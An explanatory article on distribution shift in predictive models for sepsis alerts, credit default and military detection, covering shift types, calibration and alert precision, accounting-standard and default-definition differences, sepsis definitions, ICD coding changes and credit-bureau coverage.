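# Distribution shift in machine learning deployed in finance, healthcare and defence

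## What distribution shift is and what it does to a model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it receives in use. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will develop an infection, banks to estimate which borrowers will default, and armed forces to pick out mines or vehicles in images. Each model learns a pattern from past cases and applies it to new ones, often in another place. If the new cases follow a different pattern, the estimates go wrong even though the software works as intended.

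*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does well at the hospital that developed it. At a second hospital, its predictions no longer match what doctors expect, although the model has not changed. Investigators find that the input data differ between the hospitals and apply a standard correction called importance weighting, which gives more influence to the training patients who most resemble the new hospital's. It hardly helps. They later notice that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. Reweighting patients could not fix this because the readings themselves needed converting.

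A bank that takes over a loan-default model from a lender in another country can run into difficulty because its borrowers differ from those in the training data. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warns commanders about AI systems in settings unlike their training data.

### The kinds of shift

Let X stand for the inputs of a case (age, blood pressure, income, pixels) and Y for its outcome (sepsis or none, default or repayment, mine or bare ground). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) in use differs from P(X,Y) at development. Any joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses them to sort the kinds of shift:

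P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The bar means "given", so P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a case with those inputs. In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The site has a different mix of cases, but cases that look alike carry the same risk as before. In **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases that have it look the same as before. In **concept shift**, P(Y|X) changes. In **measurement shift**, the same fact is recorded differently, whether it is an input or an outcome.

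The healthcare examples below follow Butler and colleagues. The contrast between day and night comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the recession and loan policy examples come from *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). The rest are illustrations.

| Kind of shift | Healthcare | Finance | Defence |
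|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Younger patients in training, older ones in use | Salaried applicants in training, self-employed ones in use | Daytime images in training, night-time images in use |
| Label | A disease is more common, with the same symptoms | More borrowers default, and defaulters look as they did before | A larger share of vehicles is hostile, of the same types as before |
| Concept | A new treatment protocol changes which patients recover | A recession or a new loan policy changes who defaults | An enemy starts to disguise launchers as civilian lorries |
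| Measurement | Different imaging equipment renders the same disease differently | Two banks count a loan as in default after different numbers of days | A new sensor renders the same vehicle differently |

The problem is older than these names. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the concept of covariate shift in 2000. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) collected the work that followed in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book that grew out of a 2006 workshop and used "dataset shift" for the general case. The terms still vary. Label shift is also called prior probability shift and target shift, as Tasche (2026) notes in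 *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" to include classes that were absent from training, such as a fox among cats and dogs. Because of this variation, it is safer to compare studies by the formulas they use to define a shift than by the names they give it.

Covariate shift is harmless to a model that has the right P(Y|X). In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but the risk for a person with given habits stays the same, so a correct model needs no change. Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and they tend to do so best where training cases were plentiful. A straight line fitted to a curve can be close to it over one range of X and far from it over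 another, and a new site's cases may fall mostly in the second range. Something similar happens to the detectors in *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding surface landmines in images from drones and ground vehicles. Their ranking on familiar test images did not hold when conditions such as location, terrain and lighting changed, and larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones.

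Label shift also changes P(Y|X), and Bayes' rule gives the exact change. Every case's odds are multiplied by the same factor, which is the new odds of the outcome in the population divided by the old odds. If 7% of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 2% at another, the factor is (2/98) ÷ (7/93), or about 0.27. A patient with a true risk of 30% at the first hospital would then have a risk of about 10% at the second, and a model that still outputs 30% would overstate the risk about threefold. The term "concept shift" is best reserved for changes in P(Y|X) that no such factor can explain.

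Storkey models measurement shift, which he calls domain shift, as a change in the function f that turns a true quantity x₀ into the recorded value x = f(x₀). The outcome relates to x₀ in the same way at every site, but its relation to x changes with f, so measurement shift can look like concept shift in the data. For example, doctors check lactate, a blood marker, in suspected sepsis. A reading of 2 millimoles per litre equals about 18 milligrams per decilitre, and a model built on the first unit will treat an 18 as an extreme emergency. Nothing about the patient has changed, so undoing f is enough to correct the problem. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) bases its method on this property, though undoing f cannot recover detail that a coarser sensor never captured. The way outcomes are measured can also change. When Sepsis-3 replaced the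 Sepsis-2 definition, the criterion changed from inflammation to organ dysfunction, and a different group of patients counted as septic.

Few real shifts are of only one kind. Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare, several parts of P(X,Y) usually change together. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* is consistent with that view. Its models generally did worse away from the site where they were trained, and the inputs differed between sites, but correcting for covariate shift helped little. It may also be impossible to tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) considers sites whose outcomes have not yet been observed. Under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so telling them apart requires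 knowing how the data were generated.

### Differences between sites, change over time and structural variation

Hospitals differ from one another, and each can also change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both. In US Veterans Affairs hospitals, the incidence of kidney injury acquired during a stay fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the problems have to be detected differently. When a model gets worse over time, its current performance can be compared with an earlier, better record. A model that never suited a site performs badly there from the first day, so a chart of its performance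 will show no fall.

Some differences between sites, called *structural variation*, persist because of laws, institutions or physical conditions. A difference is structural if more careful data collection would not remove it. Lasko and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for clinical models, separating experimental sources of failure, which researchers can control, from inherent sources, which come from the way the data arise.

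Two hospitals may use different codes for the same laboratory test, but careful mapping removes that difference. Structural differences remain however good the records are. For example, a referral centre can receive the sickest patients of its region. A doctor's decision to order a test also depends on local habit, and it determines which patients have a result at all. In finance, the lasting differences are in language, reporting standards, the maturity of credit markets and the make-up of loan portfolios. In defence, they are in the terrain, sensors and routines of military theatres and units.

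Many cases are mixed. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* tested a model that predicts stays of more than four days. The local data dictionary did not record exactly when the count began, which better documentation would fix. But discharge rules, social support and bed management also affect what "more than four days" means at a given hospital, and these differences would remain even with better documentation. Lasko and colleagues argue that failures often come from inherent causes, but they know of no experiment that has measured what share do.

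Local practice also affects the outcomes themselves, so P(Y|X) includes the effect of whatever the hospital did about X. Lasko and colleagues retell the case of a 1997 model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because staff were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model's predictions were right for patients under usual hospital care, but it would have been dangerous to use them to decide who could go home. Lasko and colleagues class this as a model applied to the wrong question, and more careful recording of asthma would not have helped.

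### What a shift does to rankings, probabilities and alerts

A model can fail at a new site in one respect and still perform well in another, so a single measure of performance is a poor guide. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases, and it is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

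Shift can make a model worse at ranking patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular disease models, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. They also report a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients with similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent skill depended on these patient and hospital factors, which may differ at another hospital.

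Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the outcome. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the cases, which stays the same even if every prediction is halved. The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, worsened over time with no systematic decline in AUROC. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted mortality in 2001 was 5.6%, while observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% and observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. Calibration can also be poor despite a high AUROC when a model is moved to a new place. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk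 stratification*, a paper on thyroid cancer that resists radioiodine treatment, reports an AUROC near 0.90 at an outside centre, where there were only 61% as many cases as predicted.

Miscalibration matters even when a model ranks people very well, because people use risk thresholds to make decisions. A clinic that offers a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious prostate cancer will perform many needless biopsies if its model overstates the risk. If a lender refuses applicants above a 5% risk of default and its model doubles every risk, it will turn away people whose real risk is 3%.

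Alerts bring in a further quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity (the share of true cases that trigger an alert), on specificity (the share of other cases that do not) and on the prevalence p, the share of all cases that are positive:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 7% develop sepsis. The model catches 42 of the 70 true cases and raises 93 false alerts among the other 930 patients, so 42 of its 135 alerts are correct, a PPV of about 31%. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 2% develop sepsis, it catches 12 of 20 cases and raises 98 false alerts, and the PPV is 12/110, or about 11%. The number of false alerts for each true one is about two at the first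 hospital and about eight at the second.

The model ranks patients as well at the second hospital as at the first. AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case, so it does not depend on the number of each, and pure label shift leaves AUROC, sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The model can still become unusable, because eight out of nine of the alerts that nurses answer are false. In security work, positive cases can be much rarer. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, studied shift in cybersecurity data for the US Air Force, including the detection of network intrusions. If one network event in a thousand were hostile, the sensitivity and specificity above would give a PPV of 0.6%.

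The range from 2% to 7% is realistic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where the incidence of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was 0.85. MetroHealth also had the higher specificity (96% against 88%), but sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of its analysed encounters, against 6.4% of Oregon's. By the formula, if MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, about half its alerts would have been correct.

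A PPV also depends on what counts as one alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a PPV of 14.5% for the same product when it counted each hospital stay once, and about 4% when it counted every prediction.

These differences remained even though all four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had already tuned the model to their own past patients. The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer alerts and missed more of its septic patients.

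## Differences in language and reporting standards

A credit model uses profit, debt and missed payments. A sepsis model uses diagnoses and laboratory results, and someone later decides which patients had sepsis. All of this data depends on rules, such as an accounting standard, a code list or a legal definition of default. When a model moves to a site with different rules, the same firm or patient is recorded with different values. Most of this is measurement shift, and it is structural because a bank or hospital cannot change the rules it reports under.

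### Why the rules stay different

National law makes accounting standards binding. The International Accounting Standards Board in London writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), but each country decides whether and when its companies use them. The European Union adopts each new standard through a separate legal act. According to the text of one such act on the legal register Europalov, the Commission consulted an advisory group and checked the standard against conditions in a 2002 regulation. The United States requires its own listed companies to use US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), which an American board writes. Japan lets listed companies choose between several sets of rules. Taxes, dividend limits and bank capital can all depend on reported figures, so governments have reasons to keep control of the accounting rules.

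Differences in reporting standards are arguably becoming a smaller problem for models that cover large listed firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require IFRS for most of their listed companies, and the figures from large listed firms in Europe, Australia and Singapore are far more alike than they were in 2000. But most business borrowers are not listed, and unlisted companies in many of these countries still report under national rules. IFRS may therefore have done little to make the accounts of a bank's small business borrowers more comparable.

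Some countries' accounting standards also match IFRS only partly. Vietnam's is one, and its banks, securities firms and other corporations each use a different statement layout. *FinStat2SQL* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about the accounts of 200 Vietnamese companies. A plain text search for "net income" fails because the Vietnamese accounts call the line "profit after tax", so the system matches names by meaning. This does not help when two lines share a name but measure different things.

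### One firm under two accounting standards

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, development spending of 20 and other costs of 70. If it *expenses* development, it charges the whole 20 against this year's profit, and its operating profit is 10. If it *capitalises* development, it records the 20 as an asset and writes it off over several years. Over five years the annual charge is 4, so this year's operating profit is 100 − 4 − 70 = 26, even though the firm's spending and sales are the same.

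US GAAP generally requires companies to expense research and development costs. IAS 38, an IFRS standard, requires them to expense research but capitalise development once they meet certain conditions. The accounting firm PwC lists six conditions. The company must show that the project is technically feasible and the result will probably bring in money, and that the company intends to finish the project, has the resources to do so, can use or sell the result, and can measure the cost. In KPMG's example, companies generally capitalise the development costs of a car prototype under IFRS and expense them under US GAAP.

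Suppose a default model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.05 for each extra percentage point of operating margin. If it estimates the firm's risk at 4% with a margin of 10%, it would estimate 1.8% with a margin of 26%. A lender that refuses applicants above 3% would reject the firm under one reporting standard and accept it under the other. A model built on American companies would tend to understate the risk of European carmakers, and one built on European companies would overstate the risk of American firms.

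A fixed correction for each country would not solve this, because the gap changes with the age of the firm's spending. The table shows the same firm if it spends 20 on development every year, ignoring tax and assuming that its other costs include no depreciation.

| | Expensed, every year | Capitalised, first year | Capitalised, fifth year onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for development | 20 | 4 | 20 |
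| Operating profit | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Profit before write-offs | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Development asset at year end | 0 | 16 | 40 |

By the fifth year, the firm is writing off 4 from each of five years' spending, and its operating profit is 10 under both treatments. Some other ratios continue to differ. Lenders often compare debt with profit before write-offs, and if the firm owes 60, that ratio is 6 under one treatment and 2 under the other for as long as the spending continues. If the firm's spending keeps growing, its operating profit also continues to differ between the two treatments.

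The gap also depends on the industry. Under IFRS, companies still expense most of the intangible assets they create themselves, according to *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, a summary by the accountancy institute ICAEW. Drug companies usually expense development costs until a regulator approves the product, because they cannot show feasibility earlier. Even two similar firms in one country may differ. KPMG regards technical feasibility as the key condition and notes that the standard does not define when a project reaches it.

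An analyst can convert IFRS figures to the American basis because IFRS accounts disclose how much development spending a company capitalised and how much it wrote off. In this example, the American figure is 26 + 4 − 20 = 10. Converting the other way requires guesswork, because US accounts give a total for research and development without showing how much of it would have met the six conditions. It is therefore better to put all the accounts on the American basis when building one model for both groups. This loses some information, since a company that capitalises has judged its project feasible, and that judgement may be a clue to its prospects.

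Software is an exception to the American rule. Deloitte explains that US GAAP requires companies to capitalise some costs of software for their own use once the preliminary stage of the project is over. An amendment removes these project stages for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, according to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026). IAS 38 is also under review, and *Intangible Assets*, a page from the European financial reporting advisory group EFRAG, records complaints about nearly every part of it. Any formula for converting between the two standards will need updating as the rules change.

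### IFRS 18, a shift with a known date

The accounting standard IFRS 18 will cause a shift that affects credit models across much of the world. Most shifts arrive without warning, but the date of this one is known. IFRS 18 applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces IAS 1, the standard on how companies present their accounts. It requires companies to sort income and expenses into operating, investing and financing categories and, for the first time under IFRS, defines operating profit. It does not change net profit.

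Until now, companies have defined operating profit in different ways. Suppose a company reports an operating profit of 26, including 6 from its share of a joint venture. IFRS 18 places that share in the investing category, so operating profit falls to 20 although the business hasn't changed. IFRS 18 also changes cash flow figures. The draft EU act in the Council of the European Union's register lists IAS 7, the standard on cash flow statements, among the standards that IFRS 18 amends. Many companies that now classify interest payments as operating cash flows will have to classify them as financing cash flows.

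IFRS 18 makes companies easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with their own past results. A default model trained on operating margins up to 2026 will receive margins calculated differently in 2027, so its inputs will jump. Companies must restate their 2026 figures under the new rules and reconcile them with the old ones, which gives every firm one year measured both ways. A bank can use those pairs to estimate how each input changes and correct for it, and it can add the date of the change to its monitoring plan now. Banks and insurers follow partly different rules under IFRS 18, so a model that rates financial companies needs a separate check.

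### When a loan counts as in default

Accounting rules mostly affect a credit model's inputs, while the definition of default affects the outcome it predicts. The international Basel rules for banks generally treat a borrower as in default after 90 days of arrears, or earlier if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay. American capital rules for the largest banks use 180 days for mortgages and credit cards and 120 days for other consumer loans. In the EU, the day count for a consumer starts only when the overdue sum exceeds both €100 and 1% of what the borrower owes the bank. Supervisors set these limits to decide how much capital a bank must hold, and making data comparable for model builders is at best a secondary aim.

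If 300 of 10,000 credit card borrowers reach 90 days of arrears and 180 of those go on to reach 180 days, the default rate is 3% by the 90-day definition and 1.8% by the 180-day definition. A model perfectly calibrated to the 90-day definition would overstate 180-day defaults by two-thirds.

Rescaling the probabilities would correct the average but might not correct the ranking. The 120 borrowers who recover between the two dates may have irregular incomes and pay late but in full, and their characteristics may differ from those of borrowers who never pay. In that case P(X|Y) has changed as well as P(Y), so the shift is not purely label shift. A bank that plans ahead can easily address this by storing the number of days in arrears and the sum overdue each month, rather than only a default flag, so that it can compute the outcome under either definition. The "unlikely to pay" test is harder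 to recompute because it depends on the judgement of bank staff.

### Can language be separated from reporting standard?

Banks and investors increasingly use large language models to extract figures from company reports, so differences in language, as well as in accounting standards, may cause distribution shift. Several benchmarks compare results across countries, but none of them changes one factor while holding the rest fixed.

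*FINDEEPRESEARCH* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 AI systems on writing a structured analysis of each of 64 listed companies, eight from each of eight markets. Each analysis was marked out of 350 against reference answers that experts had checked. The marks covered 247 items, from simple facts and calculations to interpretation. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, earned 37.9% of the marks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that China and Hong Kong were harder for the systems because of the Chinese language.

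The table below shows averages of the 16 systems' published scores for each market, with an accounting column added for comparison.

| Market | Language | Accounting rules | Average of 16 systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | English | Based on IFRS | 28.9 | 39.8 |
| Singapore | English | Based on IFRS | 28.7 | 46.7 |
| Australia | English | Based on IFRS | 28.6 | 41.7 |
| United States | English | US GAAP | 25.4 | 42.5 |
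| United Kingdom | English | IFRS | 25.2 | 43.0 |
| Hong Kong | Traditional Chinese | Based on IFRS | 23.6 | 36.4 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | Largely based on IFRS | 22.5 | 38.9 |
| China | Simplified Chinese | National, close to IFRS | 22.0 | 34.7 |

The averages for Hong Kong and Singapore, which have nearly the same accounting rules but differ in language, are five points apart. The averages for the United States and the United Kingdom, which share a language but differ in accounting rules, are almost equal. These comparisons suggest that language matters more than accounting rules, but they do not give a reliable estimate of its effect. The United Kingdom and Australia share both a language and accounting rules, and their averages still differ by more than three points. With only eight companies per market, the choice of companies, the length of their reports and the amount written about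 them online could produce gaps of this size.

A later system shows that much of the difference between markets is avoidable. *FINNEXTASSIST* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 48.5 on the same benchmark, against 38.0 for the best competing system. Before analysing a company, the system selects the accounting standard, currency and financial year that apply. It takes figures from official filings where it can, and a small specialised model maps equivalent line items, such as the Chinese and Japanese words for revenue, to one common field. Separate programs do the arithmetic. The score rose by 14.4 points in China and 11.9 in Hong Kong over the best earlier result in each market, but by only 3.5 in Singapore. The gap between the United States and China shrank from 7.6 points to 2.4.

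Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in those markets to internationally aligned standards and less of a language problem. This explanation combines language and accounting standards, which need to be separated, and only the part about standards fits Hong Kong, which follows IFRS closely. Their tests of individual components don't separate the two factors either. Removing the model that handles tables lowered the score from 48.5 to 44.2, but that model both translates line items and adjusts for accounting rules. With both specialised models removed, the system still scored 42.7, well above the competition, so better sources and exact arithmetic probably account for a good part of the improvement.

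File format is a third factor. In *FinReporting*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted 18 standard items, such as revenue and total assets, from annual reports in the United States, Japan and China. They developed their rules using 20 companies per country and tested them on ten others.

| | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the system filled in | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.3% |
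| Accuracy on reviewed items | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.1% |
| Items sent for human review | 15.6% | 15.6% | 40.6% |

American and Japanese companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags, whereas the Chinese reports were PDF files from which the system had to reconstruct the tables. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this difference. The Japanese results support this explanation, because accuracy was within two points of the American figure despite the different language and accounting rules. The share of items filled in matters as much as accuracy, since a credit model that used this system would lack more than a third of its inputs for Chinese companies because of the documents' layout. A stronger language model may not help much. Zhang and colleagues tried six models of very different price on the American filings, and all six filled in the same share of items with about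 90% accuracy.

*MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying the language while holding the accounting fixed. Its multilingual questions combine extracts from American filings with news about the same company in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek. Of the 22 models tested on the whole benchmark, which also covers images and audio, GPT-4o scored highest, at 50.67%. On question answering, the models averaged 17.79% when the material was in one language and 7.50% when it mixed languages.

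The contrast between those averages can't be attributed to language alone, because the questions differ too. The mixed-language tasks require written answers, which the benchmark scores by their overlap with an expert's words, while many of the single-language tasks have a multiple-choice or numerical answer. A fair comparison would have put the mixed-language questions to the models with all the news in English, but nobody did this. The averages are also low partly because they include eight image and audio models that scored zero on every text task. *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (2026), a shared evaluation for research teams, reuses the mixed-language material with 344 questions instead of the original 152, so its results should be more precise.

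Isolating the effect of language requires asking the same questions in each language. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this outside finance by translating well-known English tests into 61 languages. On each of the eight tests reported, GPT-4o's average score across languages was between 1.6 and 11.2 points lower than its English score. Some of that gap may come from the translations, which GPT-4o produced, although human judges rated them about as good as professional ones in eight of nine languages, with Chinese the exception. Larger open models did not consistently have smaller gaps between English and the languages with little training text.

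Newer models have overtaken all those tested here, so these scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to the results a bank would get today. A bank can still check whether language or accounting is causing errors by running its system on companies that publish the same accounts in two languages, as many in Hong Kong do. The accounting is identical in both versions, so any difference in the results comes from the language or the layout.

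### Clinical notes and military speech

Sepsis models have mostly used numerical data, which does not need translation as long as the units are given. But researchers have begun to use language models to find signs such as suspected infection in doctors' and nurses' notes. Such a model learns the writing habits of its hospital. German doctors, for example, write "V. a." for a suspected condition and "Z. n." for a past one. A system that overlooks either abbreviation records a suspected or past condition as a current diagnosis.

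General tests of language ability probably understate this difficulty. On a broad examination that includes medical subjects, GPT-4o averaged only 2.3 points lower across Han and colleagues' 61 languages than in English. But examination questions are complete sentences, and Han and colleagues removed those that depended on local culture. Hospital notes are full of fragments and local shorthand, so a hospital learns more from testing the model on a few hundred of its own notes, with the correct reading marked by its own doctors, than from any published language score.

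Armed forces face the same problem with speech. In the 2000s the American defence research agency DARPA funded handheld translators for soldiers, and its teams had to build separately for Iraqi Arabic, Dari and Pashto. Iraqi Arabic differs enough from the formal Arabic of news broadcasts that a recogniser trained on broadcasts would miss much of what people say at a checkpoint. Allies such as NATO members can agree on a working language and standard message formats, but they have no such agreement with local civilians or an enemy, whose speech the system must often process. Armed forces rarely publish error rates for each language or dialect, so outsiders can seldom judge how much accuracy is lost.

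### One sepsis model under three official definitions

Differences in how an outcome is defined are easiest to study when everything else stays fixed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established American or international definitions of sepsis to the same patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They ran the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the four-system study above also tested, on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Staff did not see the scores, so the predictions could not affect treatment.

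Each definition serves a different purpose. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which experts designed to predict how patients with a suspected infection will fare. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, judges hospitals by SEP-1. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count cases nationally with the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. Each group would do its job worse with another's definition, which is a strong reason to expect all three to last.

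| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Correct alerts at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Cases among patients sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 44 | 6 |

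The model was trained on Sepsis-3 cases but ranked patients best under SEP-1. Under pure label shift AUROC would have stayed the same, so the definitions must differ in the kinds of patient they select as well as in how many. Among the 135,163 patients who went home from the emergency department (last row), 374 had sepsis under Sepsis-3 but only 6 under the ASE, because people who go home rarely meet the ASE's requirement for sustained antibiotics. More of the SEP-1 and ASE patients died in hospital, which suggests that these definitions select sicker people.

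The precision-recall curve plots the share of alerts that are correct against the share of cases caught, and the area under it is highest for Sepsis-3. This differs from the AUROC result because a random ranking would score an area equal to the incidence, which differs between the sepsis definitions. The model scored about 8 times that level for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 5.5 times for ASE, which ranks the definitions in the same order as the AUROC. The raw areas are still the relevant figures for judging the burden of false alerts.

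The warning times differ partly because each definition dates the onset of sepsis from a different event. Sepsis-3 dates it from a blood culture or antibiotics, and SEP-1 from signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. A claim that a model gives several hours of warning therefore means little unless the seller states which definition it used.

These results cast doubt on older comparisons. Dutta and colleagues list three evaluations of the model's first version. One used a definition based on SEP-1 and found an AUROC of 0.63, another used Sepsis-3 and found 0.77, and a third used diagnosis codes and found 0.83. The hospitals also differed, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from the definition. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition moved AUROC by 0.09. The effect may differ in other health systems and models, but it is large enough that a hospital should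 not compare two published figures unless they share a definition.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

Diagnosis codes in American hospitals changed overnight on 1 October 2015, when the hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The number of codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. A model that used the old code for a heart attack as an input would have found no heart attacks in records coded after the switch.

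Official tables linked old codes to new ones and prevented the most basic failures, but they could not make the codes equivalent. The old American rules counted a heart attack as acute for eight weeks and the new ones for four. A patient who returned to hospital six weeks after a heart attack was therefore coded as having an acute heart attack in September, but an old one in October, after the rules changed. The new codes also record details such as the side of the body. As with development costs, conversion works in only one direction, because an analyst can drop these details to recover the old categories but cannot add them to old records.

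Changes in how hospitals code diagnoses can look like changes in patients' health. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. The study identified patients by their billing codes. If staff become more alert to sepsis and record more of the mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if the alerts save nobody.

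Countries will not settle on one code list soon. Germany, Australia and the United States each maintain their own version of ICD-10, because the codes partly determine what their hospitals are paid. The World Health Organization's next revision, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022. Countries are moving to it at different times, so shifts like the one in 2015, when the United States switched to ICD-10, will recur on different dates in different countries.

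Common data formats are the main counterargument in health care, but they don't remove the effect of how an outcome is defined. The OMOP common data model, used by research networks, translates local codes into shared vocabularies, and FHIR, a standard for exchanging records, gives hospitals a common structure for sending them. Both remove much avoidable measurement shift and let one program run at many hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, all the hospitals used the same record system, and Dutta and colleagues computed all three outcomes from one data warehouse, yet the model's results still depended on the definition. The shared format did make that dependence easy to measure, since the same records could be used for all three definitions. A hospital with such data can ask for a model's results under both its staff's definition and its regulator's before it decides which patients the alerts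 are meant to find.

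## Differences in market maturity and between hospitals, wards and bank portfolios

Two banks that follow the same accounting standard, or two hospitals that use the same definition of sepsis, can still give a model different data because they serve different people and record different things about them. In lending, many of these differences come from the maturity of a country's credit market. In hospitals, they come from the patients each unit treats and the habits of its staff, and can be large even between wards of one hospital.

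### What lenders can see in a young credit market

A credit bureau collects records of loans and repayments from many lenders. Its records usually cover most of what an adult owes in a mature market, but in a younger one they may miss debts to shops, employers, relatives and mobile phone lenders. Some rich countries also have thin records. France's national register of consumer repayment problems lists missed payments but not loans that people repay on time.

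A clean credit record is weaker evidence of low risk when the credit bureau records fewer missed payments. Suppose that in each of two countries, 20% of borrowers have recently missed a payment, and that 15% of them default, compared with 2% of everyone else. The bureau records 95% of missed payments in the first country and 40% in the second.

| | Bureau records 95% | Bureau records 40% |
|---|---|---|
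| Share of clean records that hide a missed payment | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| Default rate with a clean record | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Default rate with a recorded missed payment | 15% | 15% |

The borrowers are the same in both countries, so the difference is measurement shift, though it looks like concept shift in the data. Multiplying everyone's odds by one factor would not correct it, because the risk of people with a recorded missed payment has not changed.

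The length of credit histories causes a similar problem. Many models use the age of a person's oldest loan, but if a credit bureau opened five years ago, its records are unlikely to go back further. An oldest recorded loan from four years ago suggests a fairly new borrower in the United States, but in the younger market it could belong to someone who has borrowed for decades.

Income is also harder to measure. Payslips and tax returns cover registered work, but the International Labour Organization estimates that more than half of the world's workers work informally. A lender must leave an informal worker's income blank, accept the figure the worker gives or estimate it from payments, and each choice produces different errors. Informal earnings also tend to vary more from month to month, so the same average income may carry a higher risk of default, which is concept shift.

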